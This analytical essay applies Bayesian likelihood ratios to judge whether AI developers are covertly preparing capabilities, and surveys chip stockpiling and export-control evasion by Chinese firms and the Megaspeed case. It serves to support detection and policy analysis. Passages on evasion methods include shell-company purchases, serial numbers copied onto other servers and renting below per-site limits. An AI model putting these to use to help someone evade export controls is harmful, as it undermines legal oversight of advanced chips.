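Zlotnick calls evidence *diagnostic* when it is more likely under one hypothesis than under another. The *likelihood ratio*, which measures this, is the probability of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by the probability if the other is true. In his example, an analyst who thinks troops are twice as likely to move to a border before a war as at other times gives the movement a ratio of 2. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not help the analyst choose between the hypotheses, even if it looks alarming.

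The table ranks the main kinds of evidence by how well they distinguish covert preparation from defensive planning. The ranking is mostly a matter of judgement, and the last column gives any support for it.

| Evidence | Strength | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Internal records that order the use of a reserve, such as a training run, before any trigger | Strong: they contradict the claim that the developer is waiting | Reasoning from the definitions, with a parallel in the "substantial step" of criminal law |
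| False statements to a regulator about the activity | Strong: they add a legal risk that honest planning does not need | Reasoning; BIS also looks for errors and omissions in buyers' answers |
| Purchases through disguised owners | Fairly strong, but also consistent with evading sanctions for ordinary business | BIS lists hidden headquarters and parent companies as a red flag |
| Declared reserve chips that are already training a model | Fairly strong | Reasoning |
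| Steps that the developer cannot reverse | Moderate: some insurance is also permanent | Reasoning |
| Orders shortly before a restriction | Weak: both kinds of developer hurry | BIS uses dates; the inference to intent is reasoning |
| Presence or absence of a written trigger | Weak: a trigger is cheap to write | The share-sale research of Larcker and colleagues |
| Size of the stock alone | Weak: both kinds of developer want many chips | BIS compares size with need; the low rank is reasoning |
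| Secrecy alone | Weak: nearly every company keeps its plans confidential | Reasoning from the definition of covert |

The two strongest pieces of evidence for covert advance preparation are an early training run and a lie to a regulator, but neither is enough alone. A developer may announce an early run openly, or lie to a regulator for some other reason.

Courts weigh similar lists, called "badges of fraud", when a debtor gives away property before creditors can collect. The badges include hiding the transfer, making it to an insider, and making it after someone has threatened to sue. CACI's *Factors to Consider in Determining Actual Intent to Hinder, Delay, or Defraud* (2006), a California jury instruction, says that one or more badges do not automatically require a finding of intent. McLane Middleton's *May I See Your Badge(s)?* quotes a bankruptcy judge who said that weighing them is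 "not a mathematical exercise" of ticking boxes and comparing the totals.

The judge is right that counting ticks would be a mistake, since it would give a large stock the same weight as a forged document. Likelihood ratios avoid this by giving each item its own weight. Analysts who use them must also write down their assumptions, which matters because people combine evidence badly in their heads. *Theorem for Prediction*, another article in the CIA's archive, describes an experiment in which volunteers judged a series of events that might lead to war. When the ratios they had assigned implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, they typically put the overall odds at about 2 to 1.

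### A worked example with invented numbers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an official is judging whether a developer is covertly preparing a new capability or planning defensively. To simplify, the official considers only these two explanations.

The method uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The official multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. The official then divides the odds by one plus the odds to turn them back into a probability.

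1. *Starting point.* Before looking at this developer, the official puts the probability of covert preparation at 5%. The odds are 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526.
2. *A large stockpile.* The official expects to see one in 90% of covert cases and 60% of defensive ones. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds rise to 0.079 and the probability to about 7%.
3. *Purchases through shell companies.* The official expects these in 50% of covert cases and 5% of defensive ones. The ratio is 10, so the odds rise to 0.79 and the probability to about 44%.
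4. *A clean inspection.* Inspectors who would find a covert project 70% of the time find nothing. They would miss a covert project 30% of the time, and the official assumes that they never raise a false alarm. The ratio is 0.3 / 1 = 0.3, so the odds fall to 0.24 and the probability to about 19%.

The stockpile barely changes the estimate even though 90% of covert developers would have one, because most defensive developers would have one too. Schweitzer gives a similar example from the CIA's work on the Middle East in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*. An Israeli minister described his country's economic situation as one of war. An analyst thought such a remark 99% likely if Israel was planning a major attack and 80% likely if it was not, so the remark raised the estimated probability that Israel was planning one only from 10% to 12%.

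The official is still more suspicious after the clean inspection than at the start, at 19% rather than 5%, because a 70% chance of detection is too low to offset the evidence from the shell companies. A figure such as 70% also means little without a false-alarm rate and a period of time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports how often a method of reading power meters recognises training in a single 300-second window, with the false-alarm rate set at 1%. A day contains 288 such windows, so an honest data centre would produce about three false alarms a day if inspectors treated every signal as a finding. A long run also gives inspectors many more chances to catch a covert operator, so the paper calculates detection over whole runs separately.

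#### Evidence that overlaps

The multiplication is correct only if each item adds new information. If two agencies report the same shell companies because both spoke to the same customs officer, and the official multiplies by 10 for each report instead of once, the estimate before the inspection rises from 44% to 89%. Schweitzer's analysts had a rule to rate only one of any overlapping items.

Other connections are harder to spot. Large orders may pass through intermediaries more often than small ones, even when the buyer is honest. If 15% instead of 5% of defensive developers with large stockpiles use shell companies, the ratio falls from 10 to 3.3. The estimate is then 21% before the inspection and 7% after it.

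Overlap can also weaken the evidence from an inspection that finds nothing. A developer that bought chips through shell companies may have put them in a building the inspectors do not know about. If this cuts the chance of detection from 70% to 30%, the final estimate rises from 19% to 36%. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives some reason to worry about hidden sites. It traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, but roughly a million chips would still be unaccounted for. The paper describes a site with the power of 100,000 H100s as difficult to conceal but does not rule out a hidden one.

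#### What "defensive" includes

"Defensive planning" covers several kinds of developer, and the official's 5% for shell companies is an average over them. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016) shows how to calculate such an average by weighting the likelihood under each explanation by that explanation's prior probability.

Suppose that 90% of defensive developers have no special reason to hide, and only 2% of those use shell companies. The other 10% fear sanctions or competitors, and 32% of those use them. Overall, 5% of defensive developers use shell companies. If a second official thinks that half of defensive developers have such fears, the overall rate becomes 17% and the ratio drops from 10 to about 3. The second official's estimate before the inspection is then 19% instead of 44%, although both officials have seen the same evidence. Officials who disagree about how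 much shell companies matter as evidence may therefore be disagreeing about how many defensive developers fear sanctions or competitors.

#### A disputed starting point

Nobody has a reliable count of covert AI projects, so the 5% is a guess. Officials from rival countries will probably guess differently about each other's companies.

| Starting probability | After the stockpile | After the shell companies | After the clean inspection |
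|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 13% | 4% |
| 5% | 7% | 44% | 19% |
| 20% | 27% | 79% | 53% |

The three officials agree about every piece of evidence but reach very different probabilities because they started from different ones. If acting wrongly and wrongly failing to act are equally harmful, the threshold for acting is 50%, and only the most suspicious official would act. At the 10% threshold, the official who started at 5% would act too. The officials should therefore publish their starting probabilities separately from the likelihood ratios, so that a critic can change one without redoing the other.

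An estimate of 19% justifies more questions but hardly justifies sanctions. Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses to ambiguous findings. Inspectors can ask for clarification, then investigate a particular site or team, then seek more intrusive access than the rules normally allow. In extreme cases, they could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation. In this example, investigating who owns the shell companies and where their chips went would probably be more useful than repeating the general inspection.

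### When a plan changes purpose

A plan can start as insurance and turn into something else, so not every case can be classified as simply "covert" or "defensive". Suppose that in January a developer buys 20,000 chips in case of an export ban, stores them and tells its regulator. The stock is a hedge. In June, the board hears that a ban is likely by autumn and orders a training run on half the chips, to finish before the ban arrives. From then on, using those 10,000 chips is advance preparation, while the others are still a hedge. In August, the developer files a required report that describes all 20,000 chips as stored, which makes the training run covert as well.

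Schweitzer warns that the method needs explanations that exclude one another, and that overlapping ones, such as a purely peaceful nuclear programme, make the result suspect. An investigator who asked in September whether "the company" was planning defensively would therefore get no good answer, but can often avoid the problem by asking about one batch of chips over one period. If a batch serves two purposes, perhaps running customers' work by day and training by night, "mixed use" has to be a third explanation with its own probabilities.

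Export law already covers some changes in how goods are used, even if the goods don't move. Under the BIS guidance, a "transfer" within a country includes a change in the end use or end user of chips that a company already has, and some such changes need a licence. BIS also suggests that exporters ask buyers whether they will use the chips themselves, resell them, rent out their computing power or keep them as stock. If a developer says in January that it will keep the chips as stock, an inspector can compare that answer with how the chips are being used in June.

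Evidence also loses value over time. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders said their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Zlotnick points out that even an analyst who believed them should not have taken this as a permanent promise, because governments make new decisions. Similarly, a developer's sincere statement in January about why it bought chips is weak evidence about a board decision in June.

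Reassuring evidence also becomes less informative with age. In the worked example, the clean inspection lowered the estimate from 44% to 19%. If the inspection took place in March, it cannot rule out a training run that began in April, so by the autumn the estimate should have risen some way back towards 44%. Schweitzer's team handled ageing evidence by dropping older assessments and recalculating from a fixed span of recent ones, while occasionally updating the starting probabilities. Dropping all older evidence seems too strict when assessing deception. A false report filed two years ago may reveal little about what a developer is doing now, but it is still a reason to check the developer's latest report carefully.

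A classification should state the activity, the date of the newest evidence and the date of the next review. Moonshot usually releases a major model roughly every six months, so an annual review could miss an entire model. Reviewing every three months would be more sensible, with an extra review whenever a new restriction is announced, the developer changes who controls the reserve, or power use at the site rises sharply.

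Reviewers should also record what has not changed. Schweitzer notes that analysts mostly receive reports of events, so they easily overlook the importance of things staying the same. If a developer's spare chips have stayed switched off for a year while its competitors released new models, that is good evidence that the chips are insurance, but the reviewer is unlikely to receive a report about it.

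### Can developers learn to pass the test?

A published list of criteria also shows a dishonest developer what to avoid. It can write a trigger, buy chips in its own name and tell its staff to keep certain orders out of their emails. The evidence for and against a covert project then becomes weaker. In the worked example, half of covert developers used shell companies, so finding none would have cut the odds of a covert project by almost half. If only 10% use them after reading the criteria, finding none cuts the odds by about 5%, so buying openly does little to clear an honest developer.

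Some markers are easy to fake and will probably lose their value. Scher considers having five or more employees from different divisions sign statements that no banned research is under way. He describes this as easy to arrange but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. Written triggers and public promises have the same weakness.

Other markers, such as sealed spare chips, require a deceiver to give up part of what it wants. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* offers some experimental support for this idea. Its power-monitoring method detected training disguised as ordinary use of a model despite most attempts at concealment, and the attempts that did hamper detection made the training slower or less efficient. A covert developer could accept the slowdown or inefficiency, but it would then need more chips or more time, and either would give investigators more chances to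 notice. The method needs a suitable power meter that takes at least two readings a second, so it would be little help to a foreign government with no access to the site.

Officials can also design rules that make it harder for developers to claim ignorance. Scher suggests that developers register their research plans in advance. If a forbidden project is later discovered, either officials misclassified a registered plan or the developer deliberately avoided registration. Registration also helps honest developers by giving them a dated record of their stated plans.

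A careful developer might instead keep every part of its project just short of a clear violation. To discourage this, Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could respond to ambiguous findings with a partial penalty, or with some probability of a full one. That would raise the expected penalty for a long series of small evasions, but it would also punish some developers whose records were only untidy. Unannounced inspections of randomly chosen sites seem a better first response, since officials can publish the criteria while keeping the schedule secret.

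The argument that faking is costly is weakest for research that needs few chips. Scher cites an estimate that developers could have produced about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. A developer could secretly prepare better training methods at almost no extra cost, wait for a restriction to slow its rivals, and only then use enough chips to be noticed.

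## Chip stockpiling and export-control evasion

Chip purchases are the best-documented activity for testing these criteria. The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Since then, Chinese companies have bought chips before bans took effect, rented them in other countries and obtained them through shell companies. It is usually easier to establish whether a purchase was lawful than what the buyer wanted the chips for.

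### Lawful purchases before a ban

By mid-2022 the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced AI chips in the world. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which takes the figure from the Financial Times, adds that only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, had as many. High-Flyer founded DeepSeek in 2023 and supported its research with computing power.

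The hedge fund High-Flyer bought 10,000 AI chips just before a ban, which looks suspicious in both scale and timing, but the fund used AI to trade. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that it had owned 100 chips in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, so its stock grew tenfold in four years and tenfold again in about three. The 2022 purchases therefore continued a pattern that began long before the controls. Liang gave these figures in 2023, when he had some reason to present the stock as natural growth. The fund found a new use for the chips after the ban made them scarce, but without evidence that it expected a ban, the purchase shows only that it wanted more chips.

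Nvidia's response to the 2022 controls is a clearer case of avoidance. The rule restricted chips that exceeded both a limit on processing power and a limit on the speed of the connections between chips. Nvidia got under the second limit much sooner than officials had assumed, since they expected that designing a chip to fit under either one would take years. Nvidia builds its chips so that it can switch off faulty parts by blowing tiny fuses. It used those fuses to slow the A100's connections and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800, a slower version of the H100, needed only minor redesign. Until October 2022, Nvidia had what nuclear scholars would call latency, with no sign of a hedge, because it had the fuses for an ordinary manufacturing reason.

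According to CSIS, US officials understood by December 2022 that Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips undermined the export controls, but did not block them until October 2023. In roughly that period, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, including some chips with little use in AI. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. It would have had a reason to lie if it had used banned H100s, but the analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that many of its methods suit chips with slow connections, such as the H800. This makes DeepSeek's claim about V3 plausible, but isn't evidence of what other chips it owned.

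Buyers also had little interest in smuggling while they could buy the A800 and H800 legally. CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but its industry sources said large operations were running by early 2024. This timing suggests most buyers wanted computing power and turned to secrecy when the legal supply ended. A buyer that wanted to hide its capability from the start would have had reason to avoid the legal market too.

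The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the tightened rules, is harder to judge because its buyers did expect a ban. Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reports that the three companies began preparing in 2024 for the possibility that Washington would restrict the chip. They asked Nvidia to deliver about one million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. The orders were worth more than $12 billion, and several billion dollars' worth arrived before April, when the Trump administration announced that exporters would need a licence.

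An executive at a large Chinese technology company defended stockpiling the chip, telling Nikkei Asia that "it wasn't banned at the time, and given its strong performance, why not?" The executive also said that every major Chinese technology company had been stockpiling it. If so, we learn almost nothing about a particular company from the fact that it stockpiled. Demand had also surged as DeepSeek's models became popular early in 2025 and Tencent began adding them to WeChat, its messaging and payments app, in February.

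The requested delivery date, more than the size of the orders, suggests that the companies expected the shipments to stop. A company that only expected more customers could take chips as it finished the data centres to hold them, but these companies asked for a year's supply within months. The date is weak evidence of anything more, because AI chips were scarce everywhere, and an American company that asked for a year's supply by May would have seemed merely impatient. CSIS quotes Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, describing a dinner at which he and Elon Musk were "begging" Nvidia's chief executive for chips.

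The type of chip does not show what a stockpile is for either. Nikkei Asia puts the H20 at about a tenth of the H100's power for training and a fifth of its capability for inference (running a trained model). The American think tank IFP says it is 20% faster than the H100 at inference. The two may be measuring different things, since the H20 combines fast memory with modest processing power. On either account, the H20 is better suited to serving customers than to training. But IFP notes that developers now use inference to produce training data and to improve models through trial and error, so a stock of inference chips can also help build the next model.

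Under the definitions used here, H20 chips ordered to protect existing services were a hedge, and those ordered to train models that the ban would otherwise have delayed were advance preparation. The reported orders don't show how many chips were meant for each purpose. The orders were not covert, because the buyers placed them with an American company whose records the US government could demand.

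### Leaks and delays

Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, also bought ahead of a ban. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply the processor with data quickly. According to IFP, American plans to restrict this memory leaked nearly six months before the restrictions arrived in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's worth.

Huawei got much more warning from the leak than from the official notice. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* gives 2 December as the date the controls took effect and 5 December as the date of publication, with a delay until 31 December for certain items.

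The earlier a leak comes, the more a company can stockpile before a ban. To finish six months with a year's supply in reserve, a company has to buy eighteen months' worth, six to use and twelve to store, which is three times its normal rate. If the leak had come one month before the ban, Huawei would have built a reserve of only two months at that rate. This assumes that the reported year's worth was in addition to what Huawei was using, and that its suppliers could deliver that fast.

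| Restriction | Warning or delay | What buyers did |
|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800, October 2023 | US officials saw the problem about ten months earlier | Bought the chips lawfully in large numbers |
| High-bandwidth memory, December 2024 | Plans leaked nearly six months earlier | Huawei stored about a year's supply |
| H20, April 2025 | The industry expected it, and buyers prepared from 2024 | Three companies sought about a million chips |

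Huawei's purpose is clearer than that of the companies that bought H20s. The controls were meant to slow China's development of advanced AI and hinder its chip industry. A stock of memory that keeps Huawei's AI chips in production undermines both aims, whoever uses the chips. The stock was therefore advance preparation, but the purchase was apparently lawful, and a manufacturer that expects to lose a vital component has an obvious commercial reason to store it. The stockpile is not evidence either way about whether Huawei's customers would train secret models on the finished chips.

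The six months' warning also makes the order dates poor evidence, since every kind of buyer had time to react.

### Did the stockpiles defeat the controls?

IFP sees the stockpiling as a series of failures that Washington could have prevented by acting sooner. It says delayed restrictions let DeepSeek train leading models on American chips. IFP and CSIS both say that Nvidia could not meet demand, so each chip sold to China was unavailable to an American or allied company.

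The shortage is a good argument for restricting sales earlier, but it isn't evidence of why buyers wanted the chips. A Chinese company that bought H20s to answer customers' questions reduced the supply for others as much as one that bought the same number for a secret project.

A stockpile also delays the effect of a ban more often than it prevents it. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money, but bans on advanced chips. He also said that American restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. In early 2025 DeepSeek suffered outages and stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks a shortage of computing power is the more likely cause. If CSIS is right, DeepSeek had no large reserve of idle chips.

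Even a one-year delay could matter a great deal, since a developer such as Moonshot can release two major models in that time. American analysts therefore have reason to worry about lawful stockpiles, but that worry is not evidence of a plan to deceive.

The Chinese government has reportedly tried to limit purchases of American chips, which weakens the suspicion that Chinese companies buy them on behalf of the state. In January 2026, when Washington began reviewing sales of certain advanced chips case by case, the Chinese government reportedly asked companies to halt orders of Nvidia's H200. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes a general policy of discouraging such purchases to help Chinese chipmakers, above all Huawei.

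But the policy has exceptions. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent official permission to buy in 2026, and that the authorities often ignore unofficial imports. The state is also hedging through domestic production. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. The companies want the best chips now, while the government wants domestic chips later. Both are preparing for the same restrictions, but in different ways, so an official can't safely infer Beijing's intentions from an order by Alibaba.

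### Renting chips and using subsidiaries abroad

During the H20 rush, Chinese companies were also looking for computing power outside China. Nikkei Asia's sources described plans to set up overseas subsidiaries and to work with partners such as telecom operators. Alibaba already ran data centres in 13 countries besides China, and ByteDance had them in Ireland, Norway and several other countries.

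Since October 2023, BIS has restricted the purchase of advanced chips through foreign subsidiaries by barring exports to third countries if the chips are "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. As National Law Review explains, the rule did not expressly cover renting, so Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the chips appeared free to use them in a Malaysian data centre. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew quickly to meet this demand for rented chips.

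The table gives the position in early December 2026, after the new rule on remote access took effect.

| Arrangement | Position under American rules |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buys advanced chips | Licence needed |
| A foreign data centre gives Chinese companies access to chips equal to about 760 H100s or fewer | Below the limit in the November rule |
| The data centre gives them access to more | Licence needed; centres that already did so have until 17 February 2027 to get one |
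| The chips run a commercial recommender system, as online shops and social media use | Exempt from the data-centre licence |
| Someone exports advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, except for companies with an American headquarters or parent that meet reporting conditions |
| A company on the Entity List owns at least half of the buyer | No automatic restriction before 10 January 2027, but the seller must look into the ownership |

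Holland & Knight adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates now also need a licence unless they involve only certain approved organisations.

The limit on rented computing applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and workloads as one system. If a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites with no other Chinese customers, it stays below the limit at every site while renting 7,000 chips in total. It could answer customers' questions from all ten sites, but it could not train one large model across them without linking them. Choosing separate sites is therefore some evidence that the developer wants to serve customers, though it could also be a deliberate way to stay below the limit. BIS can impose a licence requirement by letter if it sees an unacceptable risk.

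The exemption for recommender systems depends on how the customer uses the chips. If a shopping company rents chips to rank its products and then trains a general-purpose model on them, the exemption no longer applies. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule covers later changes in use, even by someone who was not a party to the original sale. An inspector needs access to the data centre's records to detect such a change, because the chips do not move.

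Companies that openly rented access to chips before November 2026 were avoiding the ban on purchases, but BIS's earlier advice had seemed to allow this, so they should get the benefit of the doubt on intent. BIS had also supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, and WilmerHale writes that this support was apparently based on the premise that BIS needed a new law to restrict such rentals. The bill had not become law by mid-November, so the argument over BIS's authority may continue.

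The affiliates rule addresses another way around the controls, which is buying through firms at least half owned by companies on the Entity List. BIS issued the rule in September 2025 and suspended it that November, though Crowell & Moring stresses that a separate duty to investigate ownership remains in force. Because of the suspension, a firm half owned by a listed company can be a lawful customer in December 2026 and need a licence in January 2027 without any change in its plans. Its purchases before it needs a licence could be advance preparation or routine orders.

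### What a seller has to know

American export law often depends on what the seller knew about the buyer. *Knowledge* includes having reason to believe something, so a seller cannot escape the law merely by failing to ask. A *red flag* is a sign that a buyer may put goods to a prohibited use or pass them to a prohibited user. Under BIS guidance that IFP summarises, a seller who sees one has to do the following:

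1. Ask about it, without deliberately avoiding the answer.
2. Go ahead if the answer explains or justifies the red flag.
3. Otherwise refuse the sale, or tell BIS and wait.

BIS can also send the seller a red flag letter. Unlike an "is informed" letter, it does not stop the sale, but afterwards the seller cannot plausibly claim ignorance.

IFP applied this test to the H20 orders, which it put at 1.3 million chips worth more than $16 billion. American rules already barred the chips from large Chinese supercomputers. To stay below the limit, the three buyers would have needed about 500 separate data centres with fewer than 2,700 chips each. IFP thought this very unlikely because AI companies gain so much from putting their chips together. It also calculated that Tencent would have needed at least four months to train one of its earlier models without breaching the limit. Shortly afterwards,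 Nvidia disclosed that the US government had acted on the H20.

This is strong reasoning about how the buyers would probably arrange their chips, but not about what they would use them for, since a supercomputer can serve WeChat's users or train a frontier model. A seller can break the rule by ignoring the likelihood that the chips will go into a supercomputer, even if the buyer has no secret plan. A dishonest buyer can also deceive a seller who asked every question. A legal finding about what the seller knew therefore does not by itself establish the buyer's purpose.

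According to National Law Review, BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre vets its clients as part of the customer checks in the November rule. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter has a red flag to resolve before the sale.

The buyer's purpose matters more under a separate provision, which forbids any action intended to evade the regulations. False paperwork is the usual evidence. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged the owner of Earthmade Computer with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China. The alleged scheme included false documents about who would use the servers, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. One shipment of 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million, allegedly went to Kuala Lumpur and then to a buyer based in China. No court has yet ruled on the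 charges.

What counts as evasion also depends on the country. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it prosecutes people who deceive suppliers about where the goods are going. A trader who sends servers from Singapore to Shanghai without lying to anyone might break American law but not Singaporean law.

### Shell companies and smuggled chips

In the largest reported purchase through shell companies, Huawei obtained more than two million advanced chip *dies* (the pieces of silicon that hold a processor's circuits) made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. IFP calls the purchases a direct violation of American export controls and reports that Washington was considering fining TSMC $1 billion.

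The Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* in January 2025 to help manufacturers comply with the controls. Manufacturers must now presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless the designer or the manufacturing route meets set conditions. The November rule removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption. As a side effect, chip designers in Israel can no longer qualify for one type of approval, according to Holland & Knight, although nobody suspects them of working for Huawei.

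Huawei used shell companies to get dies from TSMC because TSMC could not lawfully supply it, so the shell companies are good evidence of evasion. The evidence of purpose is the dies, which Huawei needed for its Ascend 910C, an AI chip that competes with Nvidia's. IFP estimated that Huawei's stocks of dies would be enough for about a million 910Cs.

The memory that Huawei had bought lawfully was for the same chips. An investigator who judged the two purchases separately would record one lawful stockpile and one violation. Together they look like a coordinated effort to keep producing AI chips after the restrictions, which is the type of connection the IAEA looked for in Iran. That effort still isn't evidence of a hidden AI model, because Huawei sells its chips, and Chinese developers mostly want them for the same work they would do on Nvidia's.

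Smaller purchases are even less informative about purpose. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports that universities and research institutions obtained at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million, often as part of large orders for other equipment. A state-owned institute bought four A100s for a communications management platform, and Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely.

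C4ADS emphasises that many of the buyers have ties to the government or the defence industry. That is a reasonable concern if the question is whether controlled technology reaches the Chinese military, but four chips are too few to train a frontier model. The orders show that people in China can still get restricted hardware, and that some want it for ordinary projects.

In September, C4ADS (2026) also identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the roughly $30,000 per chip that the universities paid, the shipments would amount to about 440 chips, fewer than the 760 H100s that the November rule allows a foreign data centre to provide to Chinese companies. This estimate is rough because the shipments included several types of chip at different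 prices.

C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips explicitly named in the documents. Tom's Hardware cites a much larger estimate from the research institute Epoch AI, which puts smuggled chips at about a third of China's AI computing power and possibly most of it. A count of confirmed shipments and an estimate of the whole trade can differ by a factor of thousands even when both are done honestly. Officials should use the count as evidence that the route exists, not as a measure of how much any developer has gained.

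One trader in Hong Kong handled $8.7 million worth of chips in a single day in March 2025. Tom's Hardware suggests that the company was preparing for the controls of April. But the shipments that C4ADS traced contained chips that the United States had already restricted, so moving them before April did not make them legal. The trader may have feared stricter enforcement, or a large order may have been ready. In any case, the trader's hurry tells us little about the final customer's intentions, because smugglers profit from scarcity whatever those intentions are.

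### Megaspeed

The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed is the hardest of these cases because much of the evidence is incomplete. Trade records suggest that it imported $4.6 billion in Nvidia hardware, about 340 times the value of the shipments that C4ADS traced through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS found that Megaspeed has a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China.

NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* summarises a more detailed Financial Times account of Megaspeed's origins. In March 2023 Washington blacklisted the Chinese server maker Inspur. Inspur's partly owned American subsidiary escaped the ban, changed its name to Aivres and kept buying from Nvidia, which had decided that it met compliance rules. To buy at scale, companies such as Aivres had to show that their customers had three years of corporate records and were not majority-owned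 by Chinese nationals. The Financial Times found that executives at a Chinese gaming company had planned to buy an existing offshore company and present it as a new cloud provider. In 2023 Megaspeed's founder acquired the Singapore arm of a Chinese gaming firm and renamed it.

If this account is correct, the organisers learned from Nvidia's checks what kind of company to buy. A three-year history is not useful evidence if buyers can get one by acquiring an existing company. The affiliates rule would close part of this gap, but only where a listed company owns at least half of the buyer.

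Inspections have not resolved the doubts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*, BIS officials visited Megaspeed's site in Malaysia in late 2024 and found servers that should have been running still sealed in their crates. Sealed crates would be reassuring at a developer that had declared an emergency reserve. They are more suspicious at a cloud company, which earns nothing from chips it has not switched on, although they could also mean that the data centre was behind schedule.

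Thairath Online reports that Nvidia carried out several inspections of its own and said it had accounted for every chip. Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China, but found that the number of imported chips did not match the data centres it could identify. Checking serial numbers can miss smuggled chips. An investigation by The Information, cited by CSIS, found that smugglers who had notice of an inspection copied the numbers from servers already in China and stuck them on other machines. An inspection that finds every number in place is therefore much more convincing if it was unannounced.

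Reuters later examined 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals, which covered $13.3 billion of hardware and included dealings with a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Mint's *Inside Megaspeed’s $13.3 billion AI deals* notes that the documents do not identify the final users of the computing power or show that any hardware reached China. If the subsidiary was only renting, it may have used the arrangement that BIS had appeared to permit. The Information has alleged that a network including Megaspeed helped move about 240,000 chips into China, but Reuters could not verify the claim.

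On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List. The legal ground was a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The department did not have to show that any diversion had occurred, and did not state in the rule that one had. Megaspeed had said a week earlier that its business was lawful and complied with American controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that Alibaba called the listing of its subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, a mistake and denied that the subsidiary had ever diverted restricted chips.

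The listing came about two years after the investigation began. According to the official timeline in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), US authorities opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. The trade data used by the Financial Times put all $4.6 billion of imports between December 2024 and December 2025, which would mean they took place during the investigation. C4ADS, citing other news reports, spreads the same sum over 2022 to 2025. On either set of dates, Megaspeed had time to acquire a great deal of hardware while under suspicion.

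On this evidence, an official could justify investigating further and refusing new licences, because the imports were very large and a mistaken refusal would do limited harm. The evidence does not support the claim that Megaspeed was secretly preparing a new AI capability. Even if investigators prove smuggling, they will have to trace the chips to their users to learn whether those users were running chatbots or training something they wanted to hide.

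Electricity records could help establish where the chips are. The Information's figures imply a price of about $31,000 per chip, so $4.6 billion would buy nearly 150,000. If they were all H100s, they would draw about 190 megawatts when running, which is too much to overlook. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the recorded power use is much lower than the imports imply, most of the chips are not running in Malaysia, and inspectors will still have to find out whether they are in storage or have been moved to China.

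## Planning for a shutdown order from one's own government

The companies that stockpiled chips were mostly preparing for restrictions by a foreign government. A developer's own government can act faster, because it can directly order the company to switch off a model. The US Commerce Department came close to doing this in June 2026, when it restricted two of Anthropic's models.

### The Fable 5 order

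On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was offered only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company received an order at 5:21 that Friday afternoon to suspend access to both versions by any foreign national, including its own foreign employees.

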